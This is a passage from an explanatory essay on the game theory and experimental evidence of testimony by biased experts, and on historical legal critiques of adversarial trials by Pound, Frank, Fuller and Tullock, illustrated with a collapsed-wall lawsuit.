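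The two biases are at right angles here, but almost any two different directions would work, with the judge combining the reports in a slightly more complicated way. In a 1999 draft, Battaglini also tested how well such equilibria survive a small chance that an expert has misread the facts. Full revelation about a single amount doesn't survive it, but the two-part scheme does, because the judge could hear any pair of reports even when both experts follow the scheme.

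The draft's motivating example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the United States House of Representatives, when environmental groups and the car industry both knew more than the House did. According to the political scientist David Austen-Smith, whom Battaglini quotes, the environmentalists talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and their opponents about jobs. The experts did divide up the subject, but the example seems to fit the theory poorly, because in the theory's simplest version the House would believe the environmentalists about jobs, where they had less of a stake, and the car industry about health. The lobbies also brought data, some of which the House could presumably check.

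A lawsuit over money is a worse fit. If the homeowner's engineer wants more for both the wall and the garden, and the builder's engineer wants less for both in the same proportion, their biases lie along one line. The judge might trust them on how to divide the award between wall and garden, but can't trust either on its size.

Experts with different biases may still fail to inform the judge if the possible answers are limited. Ambrus and Takahashi describe a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. Under Battaglini's scheme, the policymaker would ask the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military. But suppose the first says education needs 80 per cent of the budget and the second says the military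 needs 30 per cent. Those shares add up to more than the whole budget, so at least one analyst has lied, and the policymaker doesn't know which. To deter such lies, her response must leave neither analyst better off for having caused the conflict.

If the biases are small enough compared with the range of possible answers, she can find such a response. If they are large, Ambrus and Takahashi prove that she can find one only when the two experts are biased in similar directions. They then add the seemingly reasonable requirement that her decision be close to both reports when the two nearly agree. For two-part questions whose possible answers fill an area with a smooth edge, this requirement rules out full revelation even with tiny biases, unless the experts lean in exactly the same direction. She can usually still learn a good deal. Under mild conditions, as long as the biases aren't exactly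 opposite, she learns at least a fixed amount above zero in the best such equilibrium, however large the biases become.

Another difficulty arises if the parts of the question are related. Suppose cities that need more spending in total usually need it for schools. What Ben says about the total can then also affect what the council believes about the split, on which he is biased. This does no harm if Anna's report settles the split exactly. But if her information is imprecise, the council will use what Ben says to refine its estimate of the split, so he has a reason to distort what he says about the total.

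With only one expert, nobody else can settle the disputed part. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, show that one expert with a very large bias can still inform the judge about a question with several parts, but only under assumptions so exact that the slightest change would undo the result. Their later work (2007) also bears on two experts. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, summarise it as showing that when the experts observe with small errors, Battaglini's equilibrium survives under his assumptions about information but not under Levy and Razin's.

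### Do people find these equilibria?

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's scheme under favourable conditions with 249 students at New York University. The right answer was a pair of points, one on each of two circles with 360 positions, which gave 129,600 possible answers. Two reports on a circle can never point to an impossible answer, so Ambrus and Takahashi's objection doesn't arise. Two subjects saw the right answer, and each recommended a position on both circles. A third, the judge, saw the recommendations, knew both experts' biases and chose the final positions. Each player earned $20 if the judge's choice matched their own ideal, and less the further away it was, down to $5.

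In the easiest version, each expert agreed with the judge about one circle and wanted a position 60 degrees away on the other. The judge only had to follow each expert on the circle where they agreed. Over the last five rounds, judges got 77 per cent of the way from learning nothing to learning everything, and they chose the exact answer in 58 of 240 decisions. About half the judges relied almost entirely on the unbiased expert for each circle.

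The hardest version had the same structure as the council's problem with Anna and Ben. On one circle the experts were biased by 45 degrees in opposite directions, and on the other by 45 degrees in the same direction. Judges covered 39 per cent of the distance in this version and 56 per cent in an intermediate one. Across the two versions, they found the exact answer only once in 665 decisions.

The experts were only part of the problem. Most of them exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, as the scheme requires. Suppose the true positions are 100 and 200. An expert who wants the first lower and the second higher recommends 55 and 245, which still add up to the true total of 300. The other expert wants both higher and exaggerates twice as much, recommending 190 and 290, which still differ by the true 100. A judge who takes the total from the first expert and the difference from the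 second recovers 100 and 200 exactly.

Hardly anybody did this. Vespa and Wilson estimated how judges used the recommendations and found that they treated the two circles as unrelated problems. Where the experts pulled in opposite directions, judges took an average, usually giving more weight to the less biased expert. In the example above, averaging gives 122.5 on the first circle instead of 100. Where both experts pulled the same way, most judges took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. These habits are sensible, but judges who follow them don't use the gap between the experts on one circle to work out how much they are exaggerating on the other. If judges in the hardest version had made the best use of the recommendations they actually received, they would have covered 72 per cent of the distance.

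So participants came close to full revelation when judges only had to follow each expert on his own topic, and fell well short when judges had to combine what both had said. Judges still learned something in every version. In the hardest one, two-thirds of them did significantly better than they could have by guessing. But that result may not be stable, because experts in that version would have gained by exaggerating more, given how judges behaved, and the experiment was too short to show whether they eventually would have.

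Lai and colleagues used a much simpler task, with four possible actions: left-up, left-down, right-up and right-down. In a typical game, each expert's favourite action differed from the judge's, but each expert agreed with her about one part once the other part was fixed. Suppose the correct action is left-down and one expert truthfully reveals "left". The other expert can now only bring about left-up or left-down. His favourite is right-down, but he prefers left-down to left-up, so he truthfully says "down".

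Judges in these games generally found the right action more often with two experts than with one. Subjects followed the equilibrium most closely when an expert agreed with the judge about his part whatever the other expert said, and less closely when that agreement depended on the other expert's behaviour. When Lai and colleagues let each expert speak only about his own part, honest reporting rose sharply and judges almost always followed the advice. This and the result on circles suggest that how the questions are divided between the experts matters a great deal, even where it makes no difference in theory.

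Removing one of the four possibilities made subjects less likely to play the fully revealing equilibrium. The experts' messages could now point to an answer that didn't exist, as in the budget example, and when they did, judges didn't respond in the way needed to keep the experts honest. This supports the theorists who doubted equilibria that depend on strange beliefs.

There is less support for Krishna and Morgan's prediction about opposing biases. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) ran a game in which experts advised a judge in sequence. They varied the number of experts and the size and direction of their biases. Judges did no better with two experts than with one, even when the two had opposing biases, but they learned more than the theory predicted in either case. The experts seem to have exaggerated in a simple, predictable way, and the judges seem to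 have corrected for it. If a judge can subtract most of one engineer's exaggeration, she has less to gain from a second engineer, and the first is useful even without the threat of contradiction.

This correction is harder when the judge doesn't know the experts' biases. In a 2016 experiment, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon had two experts send simultaneous messages about a single amount, and told each expert only his own bias. At first the experts revealed more than they would have in equilibrium, again because they exaggerated naively. As the rounds went on they exaggerated more, and communication broke down. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) shows that a judge in a similar position may, for strategic reasons, do better by consulting just one expert if each has only part of the information and might be either moderately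 or extremely biased.

An earlier experiment suggests that, with experience, experts in these games can lose some of the honesty that helps judges. Minozzi and Woon (2013) gave some subjects instructions in political language and others the same instructions in abstract terms. At first, the experts' biases had a stronger effect on how much they exaggerated when the instructions were political. By the last round, both groups were exaggerating persistently, and Minozzi and Woon concluded that competition had crowded out people's reluctance to lie.

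## What changes when claims can be checked or lies are costly?

So far, the experts have mostly been able to lie freely. But a builder can't easily fake delivery notes, and an engineer who invents a figure may have to pay for tests that seem to support it. Most theorists who allow for either constraint find that hearing both sides can help, although each result has its own conditions.

### Evidence that experts can hide but not fake

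Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the judge can verify what they show her. They found that whether it does depends on how much the judge knows and how opposed the parties are.

Suppose three documents bear on the collapsed wall. Delivery notes show that the builder used less steel than the plans required. Weather records show the heaviest rain in 80 years. A letter shows that the homeowner refused to pay for the drainage the builder recommended. The juror counts the delivery notes as three points for liability and the other two documents as two points each against it, so a juror who saw all three would clear the builder by four points to three.

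If only the homeowner's engineer speaks, he produces the delivery notes and withholds the other two documents. A juror who goes by what she sees then finds the builder liable. If the builder's engineer speaks too, he produces those two documents and she reaches the right verdict. She doesn't have to know in advance that the documents exist, or suspect that engineers hide things, because each document helps one side and that side has a reason to produce it.

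A more sophisticated juror might not need the second engineer. If she knows that all three documents exist and that the homeowner's engineer has them, she can assume that any he leaves out would hurt his side, so he gains nothing by hiding them. But she can't do this with a letter she has never heard of. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition isn't generally enough for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If both engineers had approved the same faulty brand of cement on other jobs, for example, both might keep quiet about it, and the second engineer wouldn't help her.

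Laboratory evidence partly supports this. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reviews two experiments in which experts could stay silent but couldn't lie. Jin and colleagues found that a single expert disclosed less than the theory predicts. Sheth found that competition significantly increased disclosure and left the judges better off, though experts still withheld some information.

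Even when the two sides have opposed interests, they can't produce a document that neither has. If the weather station was out of order and the letter is lost, our unsophisticated juror sees only the delivery notes and wrongly finds the builder liable. She can't tell this case from one in which the builder has no defence.

Producing documents can also cost money. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) shows that the effect of adding an expert depends on which actions are expensive. An engineer gains less from disclosing, hiding or falsifying evidence if he expects the other side's evidence to correct the juror's beliefs anyway. If hiding or falsifying evidence is expensive, he does less of it, and the juror learns more. If disclosing evidence is expensive, he discloses less, and the juror can end up worse off than she would be without the extra expert.

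### How little proof is enough

In the example with the three documents, the engineers could together prove everything relevant. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked what a judge can infer when the experts can prove much less and she knows little about what they want or how they behave. They found that if she knows only that the experts' preferences conflict, she needs "surprisingly little provability" to reach the right conclusion. An earlier version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives trials, political debates and lobbying as examples of where this might apply.

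For example, in the damages case, nobody can prove the true cost of repair, but either engineer can disprove a false figure, perhaps with a supplier's price list. The homeowner's engineer names a figure, and the juror awards it unless the builder's engineer disproves it. If he does, she awards the figure he names instead.

When the true cost is $40,000 and the homeowner's engineer claims $60,000, the builder's engineer disproves the claim and says the repair will cost nothing, so the homeowner gets nothing. If the homeowner's engineer says $40,000, nobody can disprove it and the homeowner gets $40,000, so the engineer tells the truth. This works however biased the engineers are, whereas the judge would have learned nothing from talk alone if both were extremely biased. It also works if she doesn't know which engineer wants the higher award. If the first speaker wanted a low award, the second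 would disprove any understatement and name a high figure.

The rule is harsh on honest mistakes. A homeowner's engineer who misreads one invoice could lose his client the entire award, and a real juror would probably refuse to apply the rule in that case. The result also gets less precise as less can be proved. If the builder's engineer can disprove only claims that are at least $10,000 too high, the homeowner's engineer can safely overstate the cost by almost $10,000.

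The juror also has to be able to recognise a proof. Suppose the side that is right has a genuine document in 80 per cent of cases, and either side can always commission an impressive computer simulation that proves nothing. A juror who can tell the two apart follows the genuine document when there is one and tosses a coin when there isn't, so she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she can't tell them apart, she sees two equally impressive exhibits in every case and is right half the time.

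*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk, in which one language model communicates private information to another by combining checkable and uncheckable claims. In a courtroom, the opposing engineer could tell the juror that a simulation proves nothing, but the juror would then have to judge whether this claim was true.

### Jurors who take selected evidence at face value

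When evidence comes from sampling, each side can present only the results it likes. In 1996, Froeb and Kobayashi showed that a jury that ignores this selection can still reach the right decision, because supporting evidence is easier to find for the side that the facts favour.

In a simple version of the argument, most of a long wall is still standing, and the award should be $100,000 times the fraction of the wall that has too little steel. Either engineer can drill test holes at random points for $100 each. The homeowner's engineer submits only the holes that show too little steel, and the builder's engineer submits only those that show enough. The juror doesn't realise this and takes the fraction of bad holes among those submitted as the fraction of the wall that is bad.

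Let the true fraction be 25 per cent. The homeowner's engineer has to drill four holes on average to find a bad one, so each bad hole costs him $400. A good hole costs the builder's engineer only about $133. If they submit h bad holes and t good ones, the award is $100,000 × h/(h + t). One more bad hole raises it by roughly

$100,000 × t/(h + t)²,

and one more good hole lowers it by roughly

$100,000 × h/(h + t)².

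Each engineer keeps drilling until another useful hole costs him as much as it gains him. The ratio of t to h therefore equals $400 to $133, which is 3. The juror sees three good holes for every bad one and correctly concludes that 25 per cent of the wall is bad.

This accuracy is expensive. The formulas imply that each side drills about 188 holes at a cost of $18,750, so together they spend $37,500 to settle an award of $25,000. One neutral engineer who drilled 188 holes and reported them all would give her a good estimate for half the money.

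The result also depends on the two sides having equal resources. If the builder owns a drill and pays only $50 a hole, his engineer submits six good holes for every bad one. The juror then estimates that about 14 per cent of the wall is bad, and the homeowner gets roughly $14,300 instead of $25,000. The same happens if the builder pays the full price but has twice as much to lose, perhaps because other customers are watching. A juror who knew about the imbalance could correct for it, but this juror doesn't even know that the engineers are choosing which holes to submit.

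### Who should do the searching

Although a neutral engineer looks cheaper here, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave one reason to leave the search to the parties. A neutral investigator may be hard to motivate when his reward can depend only on the verdict.

To see why, suppose the juror can make the builder pay for the repair, make the homeowner pay, or split the bill. One search has a 40 per cent chance of finding proof that the steel was short, and a separate search has a 40 per cent chance of finding proof that the rain was exceptional. Each search takes effort worth $1,000 to whoever does it, and nobody else can observe that effort. If only one search finds proof, the juror decides for the side it supports. Otherwise, she splits the bill.

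Suppose two advocates each earn a bonus only if their own side wins outright. An advocate who searches wins when he finds his proof and his rival finds none, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. If he doesn't search, he can't win. A bonus of about $4,170 is therefore just enough to make him search. It pays out $1,000 on average per advocate, or $2,000 for both.

A neutral investigator would have to do both searches. The first gives him a 40 per cent chance of a decisive verdict, and the second raises that only to 48 per cent, because the second proof may cancel out the first. He would do both only if the bonus for a decisive verdict were at least $12,500, which would cost $6,000 on average. If each proof had a 50 per cent chance of being found, the second search wouldn't make a decisive verdict any more likely, and no bonus of this kind would work. An investigator on such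 a bonus would also be tempted to hide one of the proofs whenever he found both.

This advantage disappears if someone can pay the investigator for each proof he finds. He would do both searches for $2,500 per proof, which again costs $2,000 on average. So the argument is strongest where an investigator's pay or reputation depends on the outcome of the case. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, adds that who should search depends on how much discretion the judge has. Palumbo argues that the parties directly concerned should gather the information when the judge has a lot of discretion and nobody can observe her preferences.

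Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates for himself. He found that the adversarial procedure was better even when the investigating arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties. This advantage comes from the burden of proof.

Suppose the steel is equally likely to have been short or ample. If it was ample, the builder can prove it 80 per cent of the time. If it was short, the homeowner can prove it only 20 per cent of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone discovers the truth half the time, which is the average of the two, and otherwise guesses, so she is right 75 per cent of the time. An arbitrator who hears the parties can hold the builder liable unless he proves that the steel was ample. She is then always right when it was short and right 80 per cent of the time when it was ample, so her accuracy is 90 per cent.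 The builder's failure to prove his case is evidence that the steel was short, because he could usually have proved it was ample if it had been.

But she has to know which party is better placed to prove its case. If she puts the burden of proof on the homeowner by mistake, she is right only 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than investigating alone. If each party could prove its case half the time, the two procedures in this example would do equally well.

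### When the judge can check only two claims

So far the juror has had time to look at everything. In 2001, Glazer and Rubinstein asked how a debate should work if she can check only a few of the relevant facts. They concluded that the rules about who speaks when, and what counts as a reply, affect how often she decides correctly.

Suppose the builder is liable if he botched at least three of five items: the steel, the footings, the drainage, the backfill and the mortar. Both engineers know which ones he botched. The juror doesn't, and she thinks each item is as likely to be botched as not, so there are 32 equally likely cases. She can check only two items.

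She might let the homeowner's engineer choose both items, and find the builder liable if both turn out to be botched. She would then be wrong in the 10 cases where exactly two items are botched. Or she might let the homeowner's engineer point to one botched item and let the builder's engineer win by pointing to any sound one. The builder's engineer could then win unless all five items were botched, so she would be wrong in 15 of the 32 cases.

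She does much better if she restricts the replies. The homeowner's engineer shows her one botched item, and the builder's engineer must answer with a sound item from the list below. If he can't, the builder is liable.

| Botched item shown first | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| Steel | Mortar |
| Footings | Steel |
| Drainage | Backfill |
| Backfill | Footings or mortar |
| Mortar | Footings or drainage |

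If the builder botched the steel, the drainage and the mortar, the homeowner's engineer shows the juror the steel, and the builder's engineer has no acceptable reply. If the builder botched only the footings and the backfill, his engineer can answer either charge. The juror is now wrong in only three of the 32 cases. In those three, the builder loses even though he botched only two things.

Pointing to sound mortar is a good reply to a complaint about bad steel, but it doesn't answer a complaint about bad footings. When the complaint is about footings, the judge can fairly disregard the mortar, even though its condition is a true and relevant fact, because the builder's engineer chose that fact and can almost always find something sound to point to. AI debate protocols that end in a step the judge can check also rely on the debaters to choose what she looks at.

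The second speaker adds less than the comparison with 10 errors suggests. If the homeowner's engineer still chose both items, but had to choose either two of the steel, footings and drainage or the backfill and mortar together, the juror would be wrong in four cases, one more than with two speakers. In both versions she also has to announce her rule beforehand and keep to it.

Speaking in turn is useful here because the judge's attention is limited. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) agree that more experts generally help when experts can verify what they say. But they find that, in their setting, disclosure in turn is at best as good as simultaneous disclosure.

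### When lying is possible but expensive

Testimony falls between cheap talk and checkable evidence when an expert can distort it but loses something by doing so. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed experts who want opposite decisions on a yes-or-no question and who lose more by telling a bigger lie. Albertazzi and colleagues ran an experiment based on the model, and their numbers make it easier to follow.

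A computer draws a whole number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero. The judge must say whether it is positive or negative. Two experts see the number, and each can report a number to her. One earns 800 extra points if the judge says "positive", and the other earns the same if she says "negative". An expert loses 8⅓ points for each unit between the reported number and the true one, so a lie of more than 96 units would lose more points than it could gain.

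When lies cost points, babbling is no longer an equilibrium. If the judge ignored the experts, lying would lose them points and gain them nothing, so they would report the truth, and she would then have a reason to listen. But she can't expect them always to tell the truth either. If she believed whatever the positive expert said, he would report a −2 as a 1, losing 25 points for the lie and gaining 800.

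A single expert can tell the judge everything she needs to know by exaggerating. Suppose she says "positive" only if the positive expert reports 96 or more. When the number is 10, he loses about 717 points by reporting 96, which is worth it to him. When the number is −10, he would lose 883 points, which is not. She is always right, but he often has to give up many points to be believed when the number really is positive. In another, much worse equilibrium, he needs to report only 48, which makes lying worthwhile so often that she is right just 53 per cent of the time.

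With two experts, the judge is again always right in some equilibria, but Vaccari argues against relying on them. In them, a judge who hears an unexpected pair of reports must believe that one of the experts deliberately acted against his own interests. These equilibria also fail a robustness test that Battaglini introduced.

Vaccari defends what he calls adversarial equilibria, in which each expert sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the judge can't predict which. No fixed amount of lying is stable. If the negative expert always exaggerated by 20, the positive expert would exaggerate by slightly more, the negative expert would respond by exaggerating more, and so on until one of them no longer gained by lying. But if that expert stopped lying, his rival could get away with a small lie, and the expert who had stopped would then gain by lying again.

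The judge does best to side with whichever report is further from zero. With these payments she would be right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent alone or with cheap talk. If lying costs one expert less than the other, she should require that expert's report to be further from zero before siding with it. For example, if lies cost the negative expert twice as much as the positive one, the negative expert's report of −48 should count as much as the positive expert's report of 96. A judge who doesn't know that the costs differ and treats the reports equally will favour the expert with the lower costs.

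Vaccari's conclusion is partly due to the judge facing a yes-or-no question. He contrasts this with a model by Emons and Fluet in which the judge can choose any amount. In that model, the two experts exaggerate in opposite directions by predictable amounts, so the judge can infer the truth.

### One speaker or two?

The theory doesn't settle whether a second expert helps in this game, because the one-expert and two-expert versions both have good and bad equilibria. Albertazzi and colleagues tested this on 192 students at the University of Trento, who each played 30 rounds in groups of three that changed every round. Both experts reported in half the groups, while in the other half only the positive expert reported and the negative expert watched.

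| | One expert reports | Both experts report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right, all rounds | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Judge right when the number was positive | about 81% | about 75% |
| Judge right when the number was negative | about 64% | about 73% |
| Reports that were exactly true | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Points spent on lying, per group and round | 86 | 182 |

Adding the second expert made almost no difference to how often judges were right, but it changed the kind of mistakes they made. When only the positive expert spoke, judges were wrong much more often when the truth was against him. When both spoke, the two kinds of error were about equally common. Someone who cares about treating the parties equally might value that.

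When the two reports supported the same answer, judges were right 95 per cent of the time. In those cases, one expert was admitting something against his own interest, and judges sensibly believed him. When the reports conflicted, judges were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. These figures imply that the reports conflicted in a little under half of all rounds.

The published percentages imply that a judge who always sided with the more extreme report would have been right about 71 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the real judges were. That rule is best when experts lie as Vaccari's equilibrium predicts, but these experts lied less. When the truth was against them, they reported the wrong sign in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with a predicted 60 per cent.

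Each expert spent about as much on lying as the lone expert did, so two experts together spent about twice as much. Since the judges gained almost nothing in return, the groups earned significantly less overall. Albertazzi and colleagues take this as partial support for Gordon Tullock's complaint that adversarial procedures waste resources. They also describe an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which competing sellers lied more often and buyers became more credulous. Those sellers, however, were competing over different products rather than over what the buyer believed about a single fact.

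The design leaves out some of the best reasons for having two sides. Both experts knew the number from the start, so neither had to search for anything, and neither could prove the other wrong. Albertazzi and colleagues also didn't run a version without fines for lying. They compare their judges' results with the 50 per cent that theory predicts for cheap talk, but people often tell the truth even when there is no penalty for lying, so the fines may explain only part of the difference.

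## What did Pound, Frank and Tullock have against the adversary system?

Economic models of testimony usually start with two experts who already want different things. The lawyers who attacked adversarial trials in the first half of the twentieth century had a more basic complaint, that the procedure itself makes people take sides. An engineer who might have told a neutral official exactly what he thought of a homeowner's wall becomes an advocate once the homeowner's lawyer has hired and prepared him.

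Freedman (1998) points out in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* that adversarial procedure has a constitutional basis in the United States. Someone who values it as a protection for the individual might keep it even if another procedure found the truth slightly more often, so the critics could be right about accuracy without having shown that it should be replaced.

### Pound and the sporting theory of justice

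In 1906 Roscoe Pound, then a lawyer in Nebraska, told the American Bar Association why the public was unhappy with its courts. *The Causes of Popular Dissatisfaction with the Administration of Justice* (Pound, 1906) dealt only with civil cases and proposed no remedies. One cause it named was the "sporting theory of justice", the assumption that a lawsuit is a game which the parties should fight out in their own way. Pound suspected that this theory survived from a time when lawsuits replaced fights between clans. He noted that it was peculiar to Anglo-American law and that English courts had already curbed it.

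Pound thought the theory changed how everyone in the courtroom behaved. Even a conscientious judge felt he should decide the contest as the lawyers presented it and not "search independently for truth and justice". Lawyers treated the rules of procedure as a football coach treats the rules of his sport. Witnesses, especially experts, became "partisans pure and simple". Cross-examiners attacked witnesses' reputations, judges couldn't restrain the bullying, and people came to dislike or even fear giving evidence.

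The harm to witnesses matters because a judge can believe a witness who has no stake in the case without checking her claims. Suppose a neighbour watched the builder's men put in the steel and doesn't care who wins. The juror could rely on her word alone. But if she expects a lawyer to question her for an afternoon about her divorce and her unpaid bills, she may say she saw nothing, and the juror will have only the two engineers to rely on.

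The umpire's role does another kind of harm when both experts want to hide the same fact. If both engineers have reasons to keep quiet about a faulty brand of cement, as in an earlier example, only the judge is left to ask about it, and a judge who acts as the umpire Pound described won't do so.

Still, contentious procedure was only one of five causes under one of the speech's four headings, and Pound considered the organisation of the courts and their outdated procedure more important. All his figures concern those two problems. Federal appeal courts ordered new trials in nearly 29 per cent of the civil cases he counted, and state courts in over 40 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in the English Court of Appeal. In Nebraska, one personal injury claim had gone to trial six times. England and Wales had 95 judges to handle civil cases for 32 million people, while Nebraska had 129 for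 about one million, roughly 40 times as many per head.

These numbers are good evidence of delay and waste, but they don't show how often juries got the facts wrong. Appeal courts ordered many of the new trials because of a mistake in admitting or excluding evidence, which they presumed to be harmful whether or not it had affected the verdict. Pound objected that such retrials had little to do with the merits. His claims about partisan experts and frightened witnesses do bear on the truth, but he relied on his audience's experience to support them.

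### Frank's "fight" theory and "truth" theory

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, centred his complaint on truth. He developed it in the 1940s, most fully in "The 'Fight' Theory versus the 'Truth' Theory", a chapter of his book *Courts on Trial* (1949) that Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, calls a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods. Frank wanted people who study law to pay more attention to trial courts and less to appeals. An appeal court generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them, so if a jury wrongly believes that the steel was short, even sound reasoning about a builder's duties will produce the wrong result.

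On the truth theory, a trial is an inquiry in which the court does its best to learn what happened, while on the fight theory it is a struggle that each side tries to win. Many lawyers thought the fight was the best way to conduct the inquiry. Frank quoted the historian Macaulay, who held that two men arguing as unfairly as possible on opposite sides would let nothing important escape notice. Frank saw some sense in this, since a partisan will often dig up what a bored official would miss. But he compared the lawyers' general belief to laissez-faire economics, because they assumed that if every litigant energetically pursued his own victory, all the relevant evidence would reach the court without anybody being responsible for getting it there.

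Frank then described what lawyers actually did. They rehearsed their witnesses before the trial, so that even a biased witness could appear calm and candid. In cross-examination they tried to discredit the other side's witnesses, even when they believed the testimony was accurate. If a witness was timid or quick-tempered, they exploited that to make him seem to be hiding something. They didn't volunteer evidence that hurt their own case, and they held back favourable evidence until it was too late for the opponent to answer it. Frank compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He also stressed that investigation costs money, so a litigant could lose because he couldn't afford to look for the witness who would have proved his case.

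Competition remedies some of these practices much better than others. If the homeowner's lawyer withholds the weather records, the builder's lawyer can produce them. But the juror judges witnesses by their manner, so if the homeowner's lawyer presents a well-rehearsed witness, the builder's lawyer can only rehearse one of his own. A juror who knows that everybody rehearses should disregard manner altogether. She is then no longer fooled, but she loses whatever she could have learned from an unrehearsed witness's hesitation.

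Bankowski notes that Frank's book proposes many reforms as well as attacking court practice. Frank wanted officials to help gather evidence, so that a poor litigant's case wouldn't depend on what he could afford, and he wanted judges to question witnesses themselves and call ones that neither side had called. He also favoured experts chosen by the court, more disclosure before criminal trials, fewer rules excluding evidence, better treatment of witnesses, special training for trial judges and much less use of juries. He would have kept opposing lawyers. Most of these changes would add a neutral source of evidence to the two partisan ones, or make it harder for either side to hide things.

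### German judges and court-appointed experts

John Langbein, an American legal historian, described an existing procedure with several of these features in "The German Advantage in Civil Procedure" (1985). In a German civil case, the lawyers state their clients' positions and propose witnesses, but the judge decides whom to hear and in what order, and does most of the questioning. Lawyers seldom talk to witnesses beforehand, because a German court gives little weight to testimony that a lawyer may have shaped. When the case needs an expert, the court usually chooses one. Langbein argued that this avoids the coaching of witnesses and contests between experts hired by each side, while the lawyers can still suggest further questions and argue about what the evidence shows.

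His point about experts holds even if no expert ever lies. Suppose ten engineers study the photographs and eight of them honestly blame the builder. The homeowner's lawyer hires one of the eight, and the builder's lawyer hires one of the other two. The juror hears one engineer on each side, just as she would if only two of the ten blamed the builder, so she cannot learn from the testimony how engineers in general see the case. If the court instead picked one of the ten at random, she would hear the majority view 80 per cent of the time.

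This example depends on the juror being unable to assess the engineers' reasons. If she can see that the builder's engineer has a bad argument, hearing him answer the other engineer could tell her a great deal. Using a single court expert also has a weakness, since one time in five he will hold the minority view with nobody hired to oppose him. The parties can challenge him, but they may need an engineer's help to do it well.

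### The danger that a lone investigator decides too early

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, gave the best-known reply to proposals for an active judge. In a 1958 report for the American bar, written with John Randall, he argued that someone who investigates alone soon notices a familiar pattern in the evidence, gives the case the usual label, and then interprets everything to fit that label. Opposing lawyers delay that judgment, because each insists on an interpretation that the judge would otherwise have dropped. Fuller also doubted that one person could make the best case for the homeowner, then the best case for the builder, and then judge fairly between them.

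Suppose an official arrives at the collapsed wall and sees thin steel in the rubble. Thin steel explained the last three collapses he looked at, so he starts writing his report without checking the weather office's records. The builder's engineer would have checked them and found that they showed the heaviest rain in 80 years.

Stephan Landsman made a similar case for keeping the judge passive. Boudreau and McCubbins quote his 1983 statement that a "sharp clash of proofs" is most likely to produce the information a neutral decision-maker needs. Landsman worried that a judge who looks for evidence herself may commit to one version of events too soon and stop being neutral.

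Fuller and Landsman's defence is more persuasive when the two sides present evidence the official can check than when they offer only their word. The weather records can change the official's mind because he can read them. If the builder's engineer could offer only his word that the rain was exceptional, the official would have no reason to reopen the file, because the engineer would have said the same after a dry month. The defence also applies most strongly to an official who works alone. A German judge hears from both lawyers throughout, and if she makes up her mind too early, the loser can usually ask a higher court to look at the facts again. Later psychology experiments with simulated trials tried to find out how much a real investigator prejudges a case and whether two advocates prevent it.

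### Tullock and the money spent on misleading the court

Gordon Tullock was a lawyer who became a leading economist after taking only one semester-long course in economics. In *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (1975), he compared the English and American way of running a trial with the continental one, and he returned to the subject in *Trials on Trial* (1980). Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *Law and Economics* (2005) presents this work as a challenge to the economist and judge Richard Posner, who had claimed in 1973 that the common law was economically efficient.

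Zywicki (2007), in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, quotes the calculation central to Tullock's argument. Tullock supposed that in an average American case each side supplies 45 per cent of the resources and the government supplies the other 10 per cent. Since one side is in the wrong, 45 per cent of the resources go towards getting the wrong answer and 55 per cent towards the right one. In a European case, he supposed, the government supplies 90 per cent and each side 5 per cent, so 95 per cent of the resources go towards the right answer. He would normally expect the European court to be more accurate.

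The calculation doesn't measure what a partisan's money achieves. The builder's 45 per cent does little damage if the jurors can see through the case it pays for. The homeowner's lawyer aims to win rather than to find the truth, even when his client is in the right, and would hide the weather records given the chance. The calculation also assumes that the official spends his 90 per cent honestly and well. Tullock knew the comparison lacked evidence, and said his belief in the accuracy of European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics.

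In *Trials on Trial*, Tullock looked for a minimum error rate. If a judge and a jury hear the same case and disagree, one of them must be wrong. A 1966 survey by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had found disagreement in about a quarter of American jury trials, so the two error rates added up to at least 25 per cent. That figure is worrying, but it comes only from adversarial trials, so we cannot use it to judge whether European courts do better.

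Ordover and Weitzman (1977), in a comment also called *On the Efficient Organization of Trials*, answered with a passage defending the opposing party as indispensable to the judge, on the grounds that comparing the two sides' claims is the best and easiest way for her to see the whole truth. This is Fuller's argument without the psychology, and it has the same limit. Comparison helps if the true claim looks different to the judge from the false one, but not if the builder's engineer can copy everything an honest engineer would say.

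### A lawsuit as a contest

Tullock also argued that trials waste money. He was known for the theory of *rent seeking*, which concerns what people spend to obtain a transfer of wealth, as when a firm lobbies for a tariff. He thought litigation was much the same, because every dollar that helps one side's case hurts the other's equally, so the two sides' spending cancels out. He predicted that they would spend about as much as the case was worth.

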